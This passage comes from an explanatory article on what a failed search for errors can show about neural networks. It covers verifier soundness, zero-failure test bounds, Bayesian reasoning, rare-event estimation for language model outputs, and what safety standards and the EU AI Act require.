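No verifier reported a false proof on the plain ReLU networks in this benchmark, so these faults don't suggest that most proofs are wrong. The competition results still give reason for caution. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50 properties of a benchmark based on this work, while NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and another tool, CORA, for 18. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT proved only 35 properties of the 100-class photograph classifiers, against 127 for α,β-CROWN, so its lead on the harder vision transformers is surprising. ACT's vision transformer proofs may be correct, but the designers of that benchmark had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample,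 and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

The lasting remedy is for a verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Some tools already do this, and the organisers hope to require it eventually. Checkable proofs may become more necessary as AI writes more of the software. Vibecheck's developers had Claude Code write the verifier in two months, and it came second in 2026 with 3,108 correct answers and none judged wrong.

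### How far this reaches for language models

None of the benchmarks described for the 2026 competition involves proving something about a model that generates text. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make proofs possible. Current language models have billions of parameters. The developers of NeuralSAT list a 2026 paper on verifying large GPT models among their work, but according to its title, the paper is only a step towards that.

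The sentence classifiers come closest. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the list. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

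The proof covers the small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. The box also contains lists of numbers that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be false positives.

The other obstacle is writing down the property to be proved, and a faster verifier would not remove it. A proof about a language model would need an exact description of every permitted rewording, and a condition that separates harmful or false answers from acceptable ones as exactly as a classifier's scores separate one label from another.

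## What may a safety argument claim after a search that found nothing?

A safety argument explains why a system is safe enough to use and gives evidence for each step. A search that found no errors can be part of that evidence, but only when combined with assumptions that the search did not test. It can then support an upper limit on how often the network fails, or a lower estimate of the probability that an error exists. The assumptions are easiest to see in random testing.

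### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a network fails on a share $p$ of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws $n$ of those inputs independently at random. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the chance of at least one failure as $1-(1-p)^n$, so every test passes with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

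$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence and 4.6 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. A service that handles a million inputs a day could fail 300 times a day without exceeding the lower limit.

The 95% means that a network above the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this network has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If a developer tests 20 networks that all fail at exactly the limiting rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes every test. A safety argument that reports only that network and leaves out the others would be misleading.

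### One failure in a billion hours

The formula also applies to testing time. After $t$ hours without a failure, the limit is about $3/t$ failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. Fleet size helps justify such a strict requirement. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

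Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control computer that handles ten inputs per second. If it is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, it can fail on only about 3 inputs in $10^{15}$. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and running 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 114 years. The wait is practical only for systems that rarely have to act. If an input arrived once a month and took a tenth of a second to test, the average wait would be 16 days.

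Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that show up least often. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, ask the same question about self-driving cars. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the $3/n$ rule a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. They conclude that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

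Nobody judges an aircraft or a car on clean test hours alone, so it also matters how much those hours add to what people had reason to believe before. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After $t_0$ clean hours, this observer should give another $t$ clean hours a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, a system therefore has an even chance of surviving the next thousand. An observer who concludes from the same test that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours must have believed this almost fully before the test began.

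A good record with earlier products doesn't justify such a strong belief. By another of their formulas, ten successes in ten projects give the eleventh an 11/12 probability of success. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, applies the same reasoning to Kalra and Paddock's problem. It argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier claims, since nobody would build such a car without many precautions, but that strong claims remain hard to prove.

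### What has to be true for the limit to hold

The tests must come from the operational distribution, meaning each kind of input occurs as often in the tests as in use. Suppose 1% of the test pictures show fog, but a car spends 10% of its time in fog. If the network fails only in fog, it fails ten times as often on the road as in the tests, so 10,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of 30 failures in 10,000 on the road instead of 3. If the tests contain no snow, they support no limit on the failure rate in snow. The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand frames from a single drive give much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

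The limit of $3/n$ holds only if the oracle recognises every failure. If it detects only a share $c$ of them, the limit rises to $3/(cn)$. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement between two classifiers exposed about two fifths of the better one's errors. If an oracle detected that share of failures, the limit after 10,000 tests with no detected failures would be about 7.5 failures in 10,000.

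Doubts about the oracle matter more as tests get longer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so trust in the test equipment and the oracle may now limit what a tester can claim. Requirements have also risen. The safety system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than its predecessor at the Sizewell B plant. By the $3/n$ rule, that requires three billion failure-free demands instead of 30 million.

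The system must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures would give confidence that it has not. This is a serious problem for neural networks because retraining usually changes most of the weights at once. A developer who retrains a network after every failure and adds up the passed tests from all versions is combining results from different systems.

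### Why a guided search is not a sample

Because a guided search chooses each input based on earlier results, its inputs don't follow the operational distribution and aren't independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this an adaptive bias that testers would have to correct before using the usual statistics.

In the two-input example, the gradient search got stuck at (0.40, 0.40). If it had run for 1,000 steps, the $3/n$ rule would have put the failure rate below 0.3%, but the true rate is 2% of the square. The bound would have been wrong because the search would have tested the same point 1,000 times.

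A guided search often finds errors more easily than random testing does, so a clean result from it can be stronger evidence. But how much stronger depends on how good the search is, which the $3/n$ rule does not account for.

The rule does work if each whole search counts as one test. A tester draws $n$ seeds independently from the operational distribution and runs the same search from each, with settings fixed in advance. If none of the searches finds a counterexample, then with 95% confidence, this search would find one from at most $3/n$ of all seeds. To say how many seeds have a counterexample, the tester also needs the search's sensitivity $s$, which is one minus its false negative rate. The limit is then

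$$\frac{3}{s\,n}$$

With 3,000 clean seeds, this gives 0.1% for a perfect search and 0.2% for one that misses half the cases. The tester can estimate $s$ with a verifier, a stronger search or planted counterexamples, as described earlier.

None of these limits protects against someone who chooses the input. In the spheres experiment, 20 million random tests found no errors, which put the failure rate below 1.5 in 10 million, but a gradient search still found some. An attacker who has found one such input can use it every time. For security, the effort an attacker needs to find a counterexample matters more than the failure rate, and a failed search is evidence only about attackers whose methods and budget are no better than the tester's.

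### How far a failed search should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a network has an error after a search has failed to find one. Let $\pi$ be the probability of an error before the search, and now let $s$ be the chance that the search would have found an error if the network had one. Then

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

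Suppose an engineer thinks a small controller has a 50% chance of having an error, and that the search would find an error 90% of the time if there were one. Out of 100 such controllers, 50 have an error, and the search finds nothing in 5 of those. It also finds nothing in the 50 without an error. So 5 of the 55 clean results are false, and a clean result lowers the probability of an error from 50% to about 9%.

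| Probability of an error before the search | After a clean search, $s$ = 20% | $s$ = 90% | $s$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 94% | 66% | 16% |

The bottom row is the realistic one for an ordinary image classifier and small pixel changes, because nearly all such networks have adversarial inputs. In that row, the probability of an error is still considerable even after a very good search finds nothing. A weak search that finds nothing hardly changes the probability in any row.

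Sensitivity is itself uncertain. If the engineer thinks the search is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 99% or, because of gradient masking, only 10%, the average chance of a miss is 45.5%. A clean search then lowers the probability of an error from 50% only to 31%, and most of that 31% comes from doubt about the search. Testing could reduce this doubt, but by the $3/n$ rule, the search would have to find all of about 300 planted errors to support a sensitivity of 99%, and real errors might still be harder to find than planted ones.

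Repeating a search adds less evidence than it seems to, because both searches can miss the same errors. If each misses 10% of errors, the two together may still miss 10%, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. A second search is more likely to catch what the first one missed if it works in a different way.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Random testing spends most of its effort on inputs that are nowhere near failing. Multilevel splitting, a method that dates from the 1950s, moves step by step towards the failures and keeps track of how rare they are. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to an error and reaches 0 when the network fails:

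1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score them.
2. Set a level that the best tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the others.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move every copy at random many times, and reject any move that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0.

The estimate is the product of the share of inputs kept in each round and the share that are errors in the last round. If six rounds each keep a tenth of the inputs, and 30% of the inputs in the last round are errors, the estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.3$, or 3 in 10 million.

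Webb and colleagues compared splitting with random sampling on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already settled 500 properties of the network, 172 of which had a counterexample. Ten billion random samples per property found no counterexample for eight of the 172. Splitting found a counterexample for every one, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for the random samples. The random tests still showed that the failure probability for each of the eight properties was very probably below 3 in 10 billion, but they didn't show that it was zero.

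If a property has no counterexample, the level never reaches 0. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate falls below a threshold, which was about $10^{-109}$ in one experiment, and report zero. This does not prove that the true probability is below the threshold, because all the copies may have gathered around a near miss and left the region that contains the error. On the spike network, the method would make no progress from the first step, because about 99.9998% of the inputs have the same score and the best tenth is no closer to the error than the rest.

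The estimate also depends on the distribution the tester chose. For the image classifiers, this was random noise around a single picture, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often the network fails in use. Webb and colleagues advise against relying on the method when there is an effective attacker, who may care only about the nearest counterexample.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

A fuzzer may run for days without finding a crash. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme borrowed from ecology a way to judge the remaining risk. Each input counts as the sighting of an animal, and each path through the program as a species. The tester wants to know how likely the next sighting is to be a new species.

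The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses the Good-Turing estimator for this. If $f_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once in $n$ sightings, the probability that the next one is new is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

We can see why by setting aside one of the $n$ inputs at random. The chance that no other input took its path is $f_1/n$, so the next input has about that chance of taking a new path. For example, if 50 of a million inputs each took a path that no other input took, the chance is about 5 in 100,000. If every undiscovered fault lies on an unseen path, the next input can't be more likely to reveal a fault than to take a new path.

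For neural networks, that last assumption is the weak point. A tester could count activation patterns as species, but the experiments on coverage showed that errors can occur in patterns the tests have already produced. A low discovery probability would then show that the fuzzer has nearly stopped finding new patterns, but it would not bound the errors in patterns already seen.

A guided fuzzer, which builds on its finds, is supposed to become more likely to discover a fault as it runs, so an estimate of that likelihood from its past inputs can be too low. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests corrections like those that ecologists make when they search most intensively where they have already found something. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz returned to the problem in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, presented at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2021.

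A related question arises in differential testing, where the disagreement between two programs can be small or large. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates how likely a fuzzer is to find a larger difference than any so far if it runs a little longer.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave random text to three small language models and estimated how often a rare token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice. They first ran 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs. Random testing with that many runs would almost always find nothing, and its upper limit on a token's probability would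 then be about 5 in 100,000, however rare the token really was.

Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distorted distribution $q$, in which the rare output is common, and corrects for the distortion:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ gives the rare output}]$$

Here $p$ is the real distribution of inputs. If a failing input is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Wu and Hilton point out that this weighting can turn any search for failures into an estimator, if the tester can calculate these ratios. That would remove the bias of a guided search, but most of the searches described earlier don't provide the ratios.

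An importance sampler that finds no failures estimates their probability as zero, so it has the same weakness as any other failed search. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't look for failing inputs. It splits the network's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, so that 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial cases. This was less accurate than importance sampling in their tests, but they give an example of a probability that is easy to estimate even though searching is hopeless. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

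Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and added a form of multilevel splitting that works on the activations. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. In a safety argument, an overestimate is usually less dangerous than an underestimate.

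In these experiments the model always gave the same output for the same input. Deployed models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

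An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm over so many answers. Some of the rise may therefore be due to the judge's mistakes.

Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, but on the answers instead of the questions. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Five hundred harmless answers from the original model would only have put the upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer at 0.6%. However, rewording a request, even without adversarial techniques, could change its probability of a harmful answer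 by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

A developer also needs to know what will happen with far more requests than anyone tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability $p$ that each test request produces the bad behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that $-\log p$ for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 1,000. Then $-\log p$ has shrunk by a quarter, and after two more tenfold increases the predicted probability for the worst of 100,000 requests is about 2%. A test with one answer per request would probably have found nothing with either 100 or 1,000 requests.

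In Jones and colleagues' main test on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. The largest simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, and the requests always came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model, which the forecasts don't cover.

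### What standards and the law ask for

Older safety standards already recognise the limits of tests that find no failures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The standard also recommends stricter development practices for more critical software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still disagreed about how reliable a system developed with those practices would be.

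ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for developers to provide an assurance argument, supported by evidence, that the AI system meets its safety requirements. A search that found no errors can be part of that evidence, but the developer still has to explain why the search was good enough.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning asks applicants to define the conditions in which a network will operate. They must then verify that the network's output is stable in those conditions and that the network copes with adverse ones. A search for counterexamples can contribute to this verification, but finding none doesn't by itself establish that the output is stable across all the defined conditions.

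Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. It doesn't set a minimum budget or sensitivity for the search, and it doesn't treat a search that finds nothing as proof that a model is safe. A provider could meet the wording with a weak search, though under the Act, evaluations should reflect the state of the art. For high-risk systems, Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of robustness, including measures against adversarial inputs where appropriate.

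### What the report of a failed search should state

Since these rules leave it to developers to explain what a clean result is worth, much depends on how they report it. Here is what a useful report might contain for an invented network that recognises red railway signals:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | Version 4, compressed as installed on the trains; the search had found errors in versions 1 to 3 |
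| Property | A picture of a red signal keeps the label "red" |
| Space | Changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel value |
| Seeds | 3,000 pictures drawn at random from a year of operation, none of them used in training or in earlier searches |
| Search and budget | PGD with 20 random restarts of 100 steps per picture; every run finished |
| Oracle | Labels from two people, who disagreed on 6 pictures and settled them together |
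| Sensitivity | Found planted counterexamples for 240 of 300 pictures |
| Result | No counterexample |

The search found no counterexample from 3,000 seeds, so a safety argument may claim that it would find one for at most 0.1% of such pictures. The search found 80% of the planted counterexamples. If real ones are as easy to find, at most about 0.13% of such pictures have a counterexample within the stated space. If real ones are half as easy to find, the limit is 0.25%.

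The entries also show the limits of the claim. The search didn't cover dirt on the lens or changes larger than 2/255, and if the year had no heavy snow, the seeds didn't cover that either. The list of earlier versions matters because a developer who keeps retraining until a search finds nothing will eventually get that result by luck, especially if every version is tested with the same seeds.

Reports often leave out the sensitivity, although no other entry can replace it. Without knowing that PGD found 240 of the 300 planted counterexamples, the reader couldn't tell whether PGD could have found anything in the 60,000 runs that came up empty. If it had found only 15 of the 300, up to about 2% of the pictures could have a counterexample despite the same clean result.
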